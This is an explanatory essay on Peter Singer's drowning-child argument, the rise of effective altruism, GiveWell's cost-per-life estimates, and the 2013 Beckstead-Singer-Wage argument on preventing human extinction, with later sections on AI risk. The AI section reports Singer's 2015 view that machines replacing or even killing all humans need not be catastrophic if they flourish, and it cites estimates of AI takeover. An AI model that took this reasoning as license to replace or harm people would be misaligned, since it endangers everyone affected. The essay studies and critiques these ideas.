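# Peter Singer, early effective altruism and the shift from global aid to AI risk

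## What is the drowning-child argument, and how did effective altruism grow out of it?

Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher born in 1946, made his name writing about animals and global poverty. In a 1972 essay, he argued that anyone who would save a child drowning in front of them must, for the same reason, give money to save strangers far away. The essay became one of the foundations of effective altruism, the view that we should use evidence and reason to do as much good as we can with what we give. A movement of the same name grew up around that view in the late 2000s. Its first organisations focused mostly on global health and development, which means saving or improving the lives of very poor people now, through work such as malaria prevention or cash transfers. In the decade after 2013, much of the movement's money and attention went to preventing human extinction, and above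 all to reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

### The argument

In November 1971, Singer was writing about refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people destitute, and India could not feed them alone. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) cited an estimate that keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million. All donors together had so far given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, more than most countries, while its share of the development costs of Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million.

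His argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death for want of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving money, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death, and much of what they would give up is not of comparable moral importance.

If all three are true, people in rich countries ought to give, and it is wrong for them to spend the money on things they do not need.

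Singer does not defend the claim that such deaths are bad; he tells readers who disagree that they can stop reading. The argument depends almost entirely on the principle about prevention. In his definition, we sacrifice something of comparable moral importance if preventing the harm means causing something else about as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a good that matters about as much. So a reader who thinks that breaking a promise is wrong whatever the consequences can still accept the principle. Singer leaned towards utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, but he wanted an argument that would also persuade people who reject it.

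Singer illustrates the principle with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Someone walking past ought to wade in, because muddying their clothes hardly matters and the child's death would be very bad. Singer points out that the principle doesn't depend on distance or on how many other people could help. A Bengali on the other side of the world therefore has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child a few yards away, and a passer-by who sees others standing idle by the pond still has to wade in.

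Singer rejects the common objection that each person owes less because many others could also help. Suppose that £5 from everyone in a comfortable position would feed and house all the refugees. Singer argues that each person's obligation would stop at £5 only if everyone did give £5. Because they do not, the fund falls short, and a second £5 from the same donor still prevents suffering. He therefore considers giving to famine relief a duty rather than charity, in the sense of something good to do but not wrong to leave undone.

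Singer stated two versions of his principle, which differ in how much they require us to give. The strong version is the second premise above. The moderate version requires us to prevent something very bad only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

Suppose a parent has already stopped buying clothes just to look well dressed, and has $4,000 set aside for a daughter's music lessons. Most people would say the lessons have some moral significance, so under the moderate version the parent may keep the money. Under the strong version the parent must give it away, because the lessons matter less than another child's life. The same reasoning applies to the next $4,000, and to each sum after that, until a further gift would cause the family as much suffering as it relieved. Singer accepted that this would mean living in something close to the material circumstances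 of a Bengali refugee.

Singer thought the strong version was correct. He offered the moderate version, which almost everyone accepts, to show that even a principle nobody could reasonably deny would change the way rich societies live. The philosopher John Arthur objected that "morally significant" has no fixed meaning, so a person can insist that dressing fashionably is significant without being obviously irrational. In a postscript written some years after the essay, Singer conceded that this made the moderate version too weak, because people could get out of the duty too easily. The strong version is harder to escape, but it requires more than almost anyone does.

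### What the pond case takes for granted

The rescue at the pond is an unusually easy case because the rescuer can see who is in danger, can be nearly certain that wading in will work, and only gets their clothes muddy. A gift to a relief fund differs in all three ways.

For Singer it makes no moral difference that the donor will never learn the victim's name, but it does matter if the donor is unsure whether aid will prevent the harm. He relied on the fact that relief organisations in 1971 had experts in famine areas who could direct aid to a refugee almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on their own block. In the postscript he made explicit that nobody is obliged to give aid that is unlikely to reduce starvation or malnutrition. He drew a harsh conclusion from this, that there was a serious case for refusing aid to countries that took no steps to slow their population growth.

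Singer's essay had already discussed population growth, in a way that bears on what effective altruists did later. Some people argued that famine relief merely postpones starvation, because those it saves will have children who starve in their turn. Singer granted that the earth could not support the growth rates of the time, but replied that anyone who believed this should pay for population control instead of food. On this view, people have a duty to prevent the harm in the best available way, and a belief about the future can change which way is best. In the postscript, he also complained that readers had taken him to be talking only about food, when he thought aid should be of whatever type works best.

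The utilitarianism.net *Study Guide* to the essay groups the objections under three headings: salience, emergencies and repeatability. The first objection is that we react so strongly to the drowning child because the child is in front of us. That may well explain the reaction, but it does not show that a child out of sight matters less. The second limits the duty of rescue to rare accidents and excludes chronic poverty, which is hard to justify when a child dying of malaria is in as much danger as one drowning in a pond. Repeatability is more troubling, because the pond case is most misleading about cost. The passer-by saves one child, while a donor could save another every month. Singer's strong principle would require the donor to keep giving until it caused real hardship, and someone can be quite sure that the passer-by should save the child without being sure that donors must give that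 much.

### From an essay to a movement

For more than thirty years, the essay mostly influenced philosophers. According to the entry *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* in Cliffipedia, an online encyclopedia, it inspired Peter Unger's 1996 book *Living High and Letting Die*, and James Rachels recalled in 1981 that reading it made him feel guilt as well as intellectual interest. The effective altruism organisations were founded later, within a few years of one another.

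GiveWell was the earliest. In 2006, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were working at a hedge fund in Connecticut when they and some colleagues tried to assess charities on data, as they would an investment. They found that the data often did not exist, so in 2007 Karnofsky and Hassenfeld set up GiveWell as a nonprofit to produce it.

Singer's influence is clearer in Oxford. The philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can there in 2009 with William MacAskill, a younger philosopher who, according to Cliffipedia, had first encountered Singer's essay in an undergraduate seminar. Members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In the first year, 64 people joined, pledging a total of $21 million over their lifetimes. In February 2011, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd quietly launched a careers service called High Impact Careers, later renamed 80,000 Hours after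 the rough number of hours in a working life. The *Timeline of effective altruism* puts its founding in October of that year.

The two Oxford groups needed a legal entity with a name so that they could employ staff. They also needed a word for themselves to replace the tongue-in-cheek "super-hardcore do-gooder". On 5 December 2011 they voted for "Centre for Effective Altruism". The *Timeline of effective altruism* lists MacAskill, Ord and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who would soon write with Singer about extinction, among those who helped settle the name. They meant the Centre to stay in the background, and nobody planned for "effective altruism" to become the name of a movement. A contributor to a wiki about the technological "singularity", a hoped-for leap to greater-than-human intelligence, had already used the phrase in 2003 to argue that working towards that leap would do more good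 than giving to an AIDS foundation.

Singer's organisation, The Life You Can Save, takes its name from his 2009 book on giving and became a nonprofit in 2013. According to Longterm Wiki, the Centre for Effective Altruism helped start it before the two separated. Singer also did much to spread the new name "effective altruism" in a TED talk that went online in May 2013.

In March 2012, before the name had settled, *A Name for a Movement?* (Kaufman, 2012) described a young movement that combined a duty to help others with the idea of getting the most from one's actions. The duty came from Singer, and the second idea came partly from his essay too, because he wanted people to prevent as much suffering as they could. But he did not say which relief fund a donor should choose, and in 1972 he had little evidence to guide that choice. The new organisations set out to provide it.

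### The price of a life

Their main tool was to compare charities by what each spends to save one life. GiveWell distinguishes between outputs, such as a mosquito net that reaches a household, and outcomes, such as a death that does not happen. Outputs are cheap and easy to count. Estimating outcomes takes evidence on how many children would have died without the programme and how far it lowers that number. The newest figures in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, from September 2025, run from $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved:

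| Programme | Charity | Cost of each output | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | New Incentives | $146 per additional infant | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $6 per net | $5,500 |

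These are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024, and the cost varies considerably between grants. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) describes two grants it made in March 2024 to the same charity for the same malaria medicine. It expected to save a life for about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and for $6,500 in Togo, where treating each child cost twice as much.

The cost of saving a life also depends on how much others have already given. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, the first $1 million of nets goes to the districts with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes where there is less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. A donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life saved, so the choice of charity should depend on the effect of additional money, not the charity's average record. GiveWell rounds its figures up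 to the nearest $500 because it does not trust its models to detect smaller differences, and it says the estimates are often highly uncertain.

Saving a life with malaria medicine costs several thousand dollars, far more than the muddy clothes in Singer's pond example, though many people in rich countries could find that sum over a few years without hardship. Dividing the cost per life saved by the cost per child treated suggests that the medicine has to reach roughly 500 children to prevent one death. Unlike at the pond, neither the donor, the health worker nor the parents will ever know which child would have died.

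GiveWell (2026) estimates that the $427 million it directed in the year to January 2026 will save 86,000 lives. More than four million young children still die each year in low- and middle-income countries, most from preventable causes.

### Expected value and the long-term future

A donor who pays for malaria medicine is buying a chance of saving each child. Expected value is the way to add up such chances, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and summing the results. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 100 lives, so on this measure it is as good as a project that is certain to save 100.

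Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period, such as the next hundred years. Existential risk also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation, or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that the long-term future usually outweighs present concerns. Both views require more than the pond case, and much of the argument for them rests on expected value. A very small reduction in the chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might one day live, can have a higher expected value than any number of malaria nets. By 2013 Singer was publicly endorsing an argument of this kind.

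## What did Beckstead, Singer and Wage argue in 2013?

On 19 August 2013, Singer posted a short essay online that he had written with two younger effective altruists. In *Preventing human extinction*, Beckstead, Singer and Wage (2013) argued that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive considered alone, because it would also prevent future generations from existing. They concluded that reducing the risk even slightly would be very good. They wrote for general readers and left out most of the technical philosophy behind the argument.

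### The three authors

The argument was closest to the work of Nick Beckstead, who had completed a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University in May 2013 and was now a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Four days before the essay appeared, he gave an online lecture on his thesis. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described the lecture in *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*. He had also worked on poverty. As a student he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, and he pledged half his after-tax income, until retirement, to the most cost-effective charities fighting global poverty. According to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, and he sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

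In 2014 Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that became Coefficient Giving in 2025. Some of the grants he managed there were for AI safety, which is research and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In November 2021 he became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, and he resigned a year later when the exchange collapsed. He has since worked on AI policy and founded the Secure AI Project.

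While taking Singer's practical ethics class at Princeton in 2009, Matt Wage worked out that he could save about 100 lives over his lifetime by giving away a tenth of an average income. Kristof (2015) reports in *The Trader Who Donates Half His Pay* that Wage turned down a place at Oxford for a job at a Wall Street trading firm, and that in 2013 he gave away more than $100,000, about half his pre-tax income. The Against Malaria Foundation was one of the main charities he supported.

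In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) put Wage on the team running its Long-Term Future Fund, which distributed other people's donations and especially favoured work on making advanced AI safe. He became the fund's chair in 2019 and had left by February 2021. In those years the fund gave away about $1.35 million a year, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. EA Funds has since announced that it is closing the fund and opening one for "transformative AI".

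After the essay appeared, Singer continued to write about poverty and animals, and he discussed human extinction again in books published in 2014 and 2015.

### The argument in steps

The essay's reasoning can be set out in six steps:

1. Humanity might go extinct in the next couple of centuries. The chance that an extinction-sized asteroid will hit the earth this century is about one in a million. Engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies" are further threats.
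2. A risk is as bad as its probability times the harm, so a small probability is no reason to ignore a catastrophe.
3. We can probably reduce the risk of extinction.
4. Future generations matter as much as ours, and there could be so many of them that together they matter far more.
5. Causing people to exist can benefit them, so it would be a real loss if they never lived.
6. Extinction would therefore be extremely bad, mainly because of the generations it would prevent, and even a very small reduction in its probability would be very good.

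To show that small risks can matter, Beckstead and colleagues point out that no sane person would ignore a one-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor. But the asteroid risk is a thousand times smaller. About seven billion people were alive in 2013, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them over a century amounts to 7,000 expected deaths, or 70 a year. That is far fewer than the millions of young children who die every year in poorer countries. If only people now alive counted, a donor would have little reason to think about asteroids, so the argument depends heavily on its later steps.

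The other threats might be much larger, but Beckstead, Singer and Wage give no probabilities for them. A few months earlier, in his thesis *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) had noted that some people who had studied the dangers carefully put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century above 10%. He added that such estimates are subjective and suffer from selection bias. If the chance of extinction were anywhere near 10%, the danger to people already alive would be reason enough to act, without any theory about future generations.

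To show that we can reduce the risk, Beckstead, Singer and Wage point out that governments have already tracked most of the large asteroids near the earth, cut their nuclear arsenals, built bunkers and set up disease surveillance. They reason that governments could probably do all of these things better. They concede that it is hard to find specific projects worth supporting, and they knew of no systematic comparison of the options. They recommend more research as a first step. GiveWell, by contrast, could already tell donors roughly what it cost to save a life with malaria nets.

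### Toba and nuclear war

Beckstead and colleagues illustrate the loss of future generations with the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago. Many scientists believed that the "volcanic winter" that followed brought our ancestors close to extinction. If the eruption had killed everyone, the roughly 100 billion people who have lived since then, over about 3,000 generations, would never have existed. Beckstead and colleagues think it plausible that the suffering and death in the eruption itself would have been trivial compared with the loss of all those lives and of everything humanity has achieved. If we went extinct now, the loss could be larger still, because the earth may remain habitable for another billion years.

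The near-extinction is only a supposition, so the argument doesn't depend on the volcanology. But it does rely on hindsight, since we know who would have been missing, including everyone who has read the essay. Someone who doubts that unborn people can lose anything will reply that if Toba had killed everyone, nobody would have been around to regret our absence. The example also combines two losses, the lives and the achievements. A reader might think it terrible if there had never been any science or music, but care much less whether 100 billion people or 10 billion had lived to enjoy them.

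The philosopher Derek Parfit had made the same point with a different example at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) quantifies the comparison by assuming that humanity could last another billion years with a stable population of 10 billion, and that the survivors of the first war would rebuild that population within 1,000 years.

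| Outcome | People alive just afterwards | Years of human life lost, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 8 billion | |
| War that kills 99% | 80 million | just under 8,000 billion |
| War that kills everyone | 0 | more than 9 billion billion |

On these figures, the last 1% of deaths accounts for more than a million times as much loss as the first 99%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that survivors recover. If civilisation never recovered from the smaller war, the second row would already include much of the loss. Parfit's successors therefore usually talk about existential risk, which includes permanent collapse, whereas the 2013 essay is only about extinction.

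### What the essay shares with Bostrom and with Beckstead's thesis

Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute where Beckstead worked, had been developing the argument for a decade. According to Greaves and MacAskill's summary in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), he argued in a 2003 paper that total utilitarianism implies we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. He had also proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which says that when we act out of impersonal concern for humankind, we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

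Beckstead argued more broadly in his thesis that what matters most, from a global perspective, is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. Preventing extinction is one way to improve that path, and teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might be another. He counted an action as significant if it made the expected future even a millionth better. He wrote that he did not have great confidence in his main claim, and wanted to persuade readers only that it could well be true and deserved more thought than it got.

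The essay shares Bostrom's and Beckstead's idea that extinction is bad mainly because of what it would prevent, and it repeats Beckstead's phrase "dangerous future technologies". But Bostrom wanted existential risk to dominate our impersonal concern for humankind, and Beckstead argued in his own work that the far future matters most. With Singer and Wage, he claimed only that reducing the risk of extinction would be very good, which donors could accept without moving any money away from malaria.

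### Can it benefit someone to exist?

Beckstead, Singer and Wage count a happy life that never happens as a loss. Many people deny this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. One reader objected along these lines in a comment under the essay, saying that future generations "have nothing to lose", while living creatures have everything to lose.

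Beckstead, Singer and Wage answer with an argument about having children. Suppose a woman knows that if she conceives in the next few months, her child will have several painful diseases and die very young. Conceiving then would obviously be bad for the child, so existence can harm a person. But if existence could never benefit a person, nothing good for the child could make up for the risk of a miserable life. Every child faces that risk, so having children would be wrong. Beckstead and his colleagues reject that conclusion, so they infer that existence can also benefit a person.

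They acknowledge that some pessimists accept the conclusion. The South African philosopher David Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. Every life contains some pain, so he thinks it is always better never to have been born. The argument cannot persuade Benatar to give up his premises, because it shows only that they lead to a conclusion he already accepts.

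A more popular position is the procreation asymmetry, which Jan Narveson first formulated in 1967, according to *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*. Frick (2014), in *'Making people happy, not making happy people'*, defines it as the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a miserable person, but that the prospect of a happy life gives us no reason to create the person who would live it. People who believe this generally also think it is fine to have children. Beckstead and colleagues argue that the two beliefs are inconsistent.

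The argument has two gaps. First, parents have their own reasons for wanting a child, and we often expose others to small risks for our own benefit, such as when we drive. Second, and more importantly, the good things in a life might make up for the bad things without giving anyone a reason to create that life. Parents could then justify the risk by the happiness they expect for their child, even though they would have done nothing wrong by staying childless. Beckstead, Singer and Wage assume without argument that if happiness can justify the risk, it must also count in favour of creating people.

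Johann Frick, who had given Beckstead extensive written comments on his thesis, has since developed a theory that would explain the asymmetry. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, rejects the idea that well-being is something to promote, like a total we should make as large as possible. He thinks our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existence. He compares this with promising, where someone who makes a promise ought to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, anyone who creates a person ought to make sure that the person's life is good. Parents who create a miserable child violate this requirement, but people satisfy it if they create a happy child or if they have no children, in which case it never applies to them.

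Frick's theory would explain why future people have no claim on us to be born. But the risk of misery is a problem for him too, since a couple might violate the requirement only if they have a child. His defenders could answer that parents satisfy it as long as their child's prospects are good. That sounds right, but it lets a chance of happiness make up for a chance of misery, and it is not obvious why happiness should count only for that purpose. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, judge his account more plausible than earlier ones but also criticise it. *Against Conditional Beneficence* is harsher. It describes the account as widely regarded as the best defence of the asymmetry, but argues that three conceptual errors undermine it.

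Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects the essay's view of extinction on other grounds. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, cites the essay and approaches the question as a contractualist. On that theory, roughly, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. She considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
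- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the harms to existing people, which are the last two. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered as a result, it is hard to see what would be wrong with that on her account. A nuclear war would still be terribly wrong because of what it did to its victims. So a contractualist has good reason to prevent most of the threats in the 2013 essay, but would not give that work enormous extra weight for the sake of future generations.

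### What the authors could answer

Frick and Finneron-Burns both assume that people who are never born cannot be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to exist. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue that neither of their moral theories requires this assumption. A contractualist could accept that possible people have claims to exist, and would then have to weigh those claims.

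Beckstead judged the history of the world as a whole, and argued that adding a period in which things go well makes it better than adding a neutral one. His own defence doesn't need the idea that existence benefits people. It is close to the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains.

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Beckstead explained why he found the alternatives less plausible. He called people "extra" if, roughly, they will exist only if we make a particular choice. A strict person-affecting view gives extra people no weight, so human extinction hardly matters except for its effect on people already alive. Beckstead found this very hard to believe. A moderate view gives extra people some weight, but less than other people. He tested it with a choice between a public health programme that protects toddlers alive today from a disease and one that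 protects a larger number of toddlers who will be born in a few years. The moderate view can favour the smaller programme merely because the other toddlers don't exist yet.

Beckstead thought that only the strict view could defeat his case, because even a small weight per person adds up when the number of people is huge. Singer made a similar argument in *The Point of View of the Universe*, a book about the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2014). He and de Lazari-Radek suggest that even someone who favours counting only people who exist or will exist anyway should allow for being wrong, perhaps by giving possible future lives 10% of the normal weight. Applied to Toba, this means that 100 billion lives count as 10 billion, which is still more than the number of people alive in 2013.

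This works only if the discount applies equally to good and bad lives. Someone who believes in the asymmetry might give future happiness a tenth of its normal weight and future misery its full weight. Humanity's survival would then be good only if happy lives outnumbered comparably miserable ones by more than ten to one. Mogensen's *What does the future ask of us?* describes an extreme version, in which an extra happy life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, while an extra miserable life makes it worse. Any long future will contain some misery, so this view seems to imply that a painless extinction would be an improvement. That is a more serious problem for the asymmetry than the essay's argument about parents, because at this scale nobody's wish for a child can change the result.

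The total view also faces an objection: if creating happy people is good, perhaps everyone ought to have as many children as possible. Beckstead replied that this would demand too much of people, and that having children is not an especially effective way of doing good compared with giving to charity. Singer could hardly use the first reply, because in 1972 he had defended a duty to give until it caused real hardship, but the second fits his principle well.

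### Do more generations keep adding value?

Beckstead and colleagues conclude from their argument about children only that bringing future generations into existence "can be a good thing". Their claim about Toba is much stronger, and follows from this only if the value of each generation keeps adding up, however many have already lived.

The essay takes this for granted, but Beckstead devoted a chapter of his thesis to it. He thought that if humanity survives another 1,000 years and life goes well, each further 1,000 years like that would be equally good. On rival views, each extra period adds less value than the one before, and the total may have a fixed limit. If the added value falls quickly enough, the far future is no longer so important.

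Beckstead's best example against those views involves an asteroid defence system. World leaders decide to build it, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a great many people with wonderful lives once lived in a distant region of space. If each happy life adds less value the more there have already been, this discovery makes the defence system less important. Beckstead found that absurd, and most readers will probably agree.

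Other examples suggest instead that additional generations matter less when many have already lived. Settling one more planet for a billion years would seem extremely important if the earth were about to become uninhabitable, but less so if our descendants had already filled much of the galaxy for 100 trillion years. Beckstead shared this intuition but attributed it to a bias. In one experiment, people chose between two programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, and they preferred to help in a camp of 11,000 rather than one of 250,000. Anyone who thinks that preference is a mistake has some reason to distrust the feeling that later generations matter less.

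Beckstead, Singer and Wage also assume that future lives will be good. They cite moral and intellectual progress over the last couple of centuries, and see every reason to hope that it will continue. But Pettigrew points out that efforts to secure a long and happy future could also make a long and miserable one more likely. The essay does not discuss the suffering of farmed animals, a surprising omission for Singer.

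### What the essay left open

Beckstead and colleagues list several questions that they do not try to answer. They ask how high a priority we should give to reducing the risk of extinction, how much we should spend on it, and how it compares with helping the global poor. They also ask whether it conflicts with ordinary humanitarian goals, or whether the best way to reduce the risk is "simply to improve the lives of people alive today" so that they can solve the problem themselves. For readers who want to help the poor, they give the web address of Singer's own organisation, The Life You Can Save.

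Beckstead had discussed the possible conflict in his thesis. Curing a child's blindness improves the child's life, but it also frees the parents' time and makes the child a more productive adult, who then affects other people. If such effects spread and grow for long enough, they might matter more than the cure itself, and helping the poor could be a good way of shaping the far future. Or the best approach might be something narrow, such as deflecting asteroids. Beckstead wrote that nobody knew which was right.

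He did think some causes would lose priority. He believed reducing suffering on factory farms did very little to shape the far future, so he had come to consider it much less important relative to other causes. Singer had made his name with that cause. Years later, in *The Hinge of History*, Singer recommended ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people now and in the near future, such as enabling them to escape poverty and get an education.

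### From future technologies to AI

Beckstead, Singer and Wage never mention AI by name in their 2013 essay. In the interview with Muehlhauser that July, Beckstead did mention it, but as a possible successor to humanity rather than a threat. He said his argument would work if there were a very large number of successors, "such as whole brain emulations or other AIs".

Singer took up the same idea two years later in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015). He compared the arrival of intelligent machines with the evolution of human intelligence, which was bad for chimpanzees and good for humans. He thought it was debatable whether that evolution was good overall, and that the answer depended partly on whether the value of human life outweighed the suffering we have inflicted on animals. He pointed out that Bostrom had defined existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", not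 to humans. Singer concluded that, considered impartially, the replacement of humans by another form of conscious intelligent life would not in itself be catastrophic. Even if the machines killed every living human, that would be a very small part of the loss that Parfit and Bostrom feared from the extinction of all intelligent life. For Singer, the important question was whether AI would promote the well-being of all sentient beings, including itself.

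This follows from the reasoning about Toba. If the deaths of everyone alive are trivial next to the loss of future generations, and happy machines are as valuable as happy humans, then machines that killed us all and flourished afterwards would prevent most of the loss. In 2013 Singer and his co-authors wrote about generations of human beings living rich lives. By 2015 he no longer thought the generations had to be human, as long as they were conscious. That conclusion would horrify many people who worry about AI. A contractualist like Finneron-Burns could say that the killing was wrong whatever the machines did next.

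When the journalist Dylan Matthews asked Singer which of the extinction risks in the book concerned him most, Singer chose asteroids, because he could understand how we might find one and deflect it. He said it was "very hard to see exactly, at this stage" what anyone could do to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

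## Does the duty to save a drowning child extend to preventing a catastrophe?

Singer's 1972 principle covers anything bad that we can prevent without a comparable sacrifice, not just poverty. Human extinction would be bad, so anyone who accepts the principle seems to have a duty to help prevent it. But unlike the passer-by at the pond, someone who gives money to prevent extinction doesn't know that the danger is real or that the money will help avert it.

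### The premises side by side

If one child's death is bad enough to justify ruining a pair of shoes to prevent it, so are the deaths of 8.2 billion people, and accepting this doesn't require a theory about future generations. In an interview on Singer's podcast, William MacAskill added that extinction would also be bad because it would leave no future at all. Whether this adds to the loss depends partly on whether existence can benefit a person, but the deaths would be bad enough either way.

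The premise that the giver can prevent the harm is much harder to apply to extinction prevention. Malaria medicine is already less certain to save a life than pulling a child from a pond, since it saves only about one in 500 of the children treated. Still, a donor who pays for several thousand treatments can be almost sure of having saved someone. A donor to extinction prevention can never be sure of that, because almost certainly either humanity would have survived without the gift or it will die out in spite of it.

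The gift could also make things worse, whereas wading into a shallow pond rarely puts the child in more danger. Pettigrew gives the example of virologists who engineer more dangerous viruses to prepare for them, and whose viruses might escape. He thinks research on AI safety could similarly give bad actors a blueprint. Asteroid defence has the same problem, because the technology that deflects an asteroid away from the earth could also deflect one towards it.

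Singer said that nobody is obliged to give aid that is unlikely to reduce starvation. If the same limit applied here, no individual donor would have to give anything to prevent extinction. That seems too lenient, because we think people should guard against unlikely disasters, as the 2013 essay argued with its reactor meltdown example. But that example relies on the premise that a small chance of preventing an enormous harm can matter as much as a near-certainty of preventing a smaller one. The duty to save the drowning child does not depend on that premise.

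A $5,000 donation costs the donor the same whichever charity receives it. But Singer also counted failing to promote a comparable good as a sacrifice, and $5,000 given to prevent extinction cannot be spent on malaria nets. So the donor has to compare the two uses of the money.

### If only people now alive count

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives the simplest version of the calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He reasons that if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Multiplying 8.2 billion people by 0.001 gives 8.2 million. A relative cut of 0.1% would lower a 10% risk only to 9.99% and save 820,000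 lives in expectation.

That figure doesn't measure what the reduction would cost. GiveWell's latest yearly figures, $427 million for 86,000 lives, work out at just under $5,000 per life. The true cost is a little lower, because the 86,000 counts only lives saved by grants whose main aim was to reduce mortality. From 2009 to 2024, GiveWell directed about $1.45 billion to its current top charities, and it estimates that this will save 340,000 lives, or one for every $4,300. So $5,000 is a fair round figure, though slightly generous to extinction prevention.

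At $5,000 a life, health charities would need $41 billion to save 8.2 million people. With $1 billion they would save 200,000. To do as well, $1 billion spent on prevention has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points, or one chance in 41,000. The answer does not change much across the range of costs that GiveWell gives for its top charities:

| Cost per life saved | Cost of saving 8.2 million lives | Cut in extinction risk that $1 billion must buy |
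|---|---|---|
| $3,500 | $28.7 billion | 0.0035 percentage points |
| $5,000 | $41 billion | 0.0024 percentage points |
| $5,500 | $45.1 billion | 0.0022 percentage points |

Nobody could spend $41 billion at these prices. The Against Malaria Foundation estimates in *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) that it could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new funding over six years. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, also acknowledges that more money lowers the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's further grants. As the best health programmes reach their funding limits, prevention has to achieve less per dollar to match further health spending. On the other hand, a small child saved from malaria might live another 70 years, while the average person alive today has perhaps 45 left. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the required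 cut to about 0.0038 percentage points.

These corrections are small next to the uncertainty about what $1 billion would do to the risk. That depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with:

| Risk of extinction from a given threat | Share of it that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 part in 4,100 |
| 1% | 1 part in 410 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 41 |
| One in a million (asteroids, this century) | More than all of it |

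Asteroids clearly fail this test, because health charities could save as many lives for $41 million as removing the whole asteroid risk would save in expectation. AI might pass it, given how high some people think the risk is. Gowers mentions people who think there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone within five years. For AI to pass by their estimate, $1 billion would have to remove only one part in 12,000 of the danger, which is not unreasonable to believe about a young field of research.

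But nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Researchers can test a malaria programme by comparing places with and without it. They can't test efforts to prevent extinction this way, because there is only one humanity to observe and it hasn't died out. Two well-informed people could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand about what the same grant achieves, enough to reverse the comparison with malaria nets. Even Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute that Gowers advises, accepts that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term.

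### What a government should pay

A government must meet a much lower standard than a donor choosing between charities. American regulators routinely treat a measure as worthwhile if it costs less than roughly $10 million per death prevented. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this ordinary cost-benefit reasoning to catastrophes. They argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, even if only its present citizens count.

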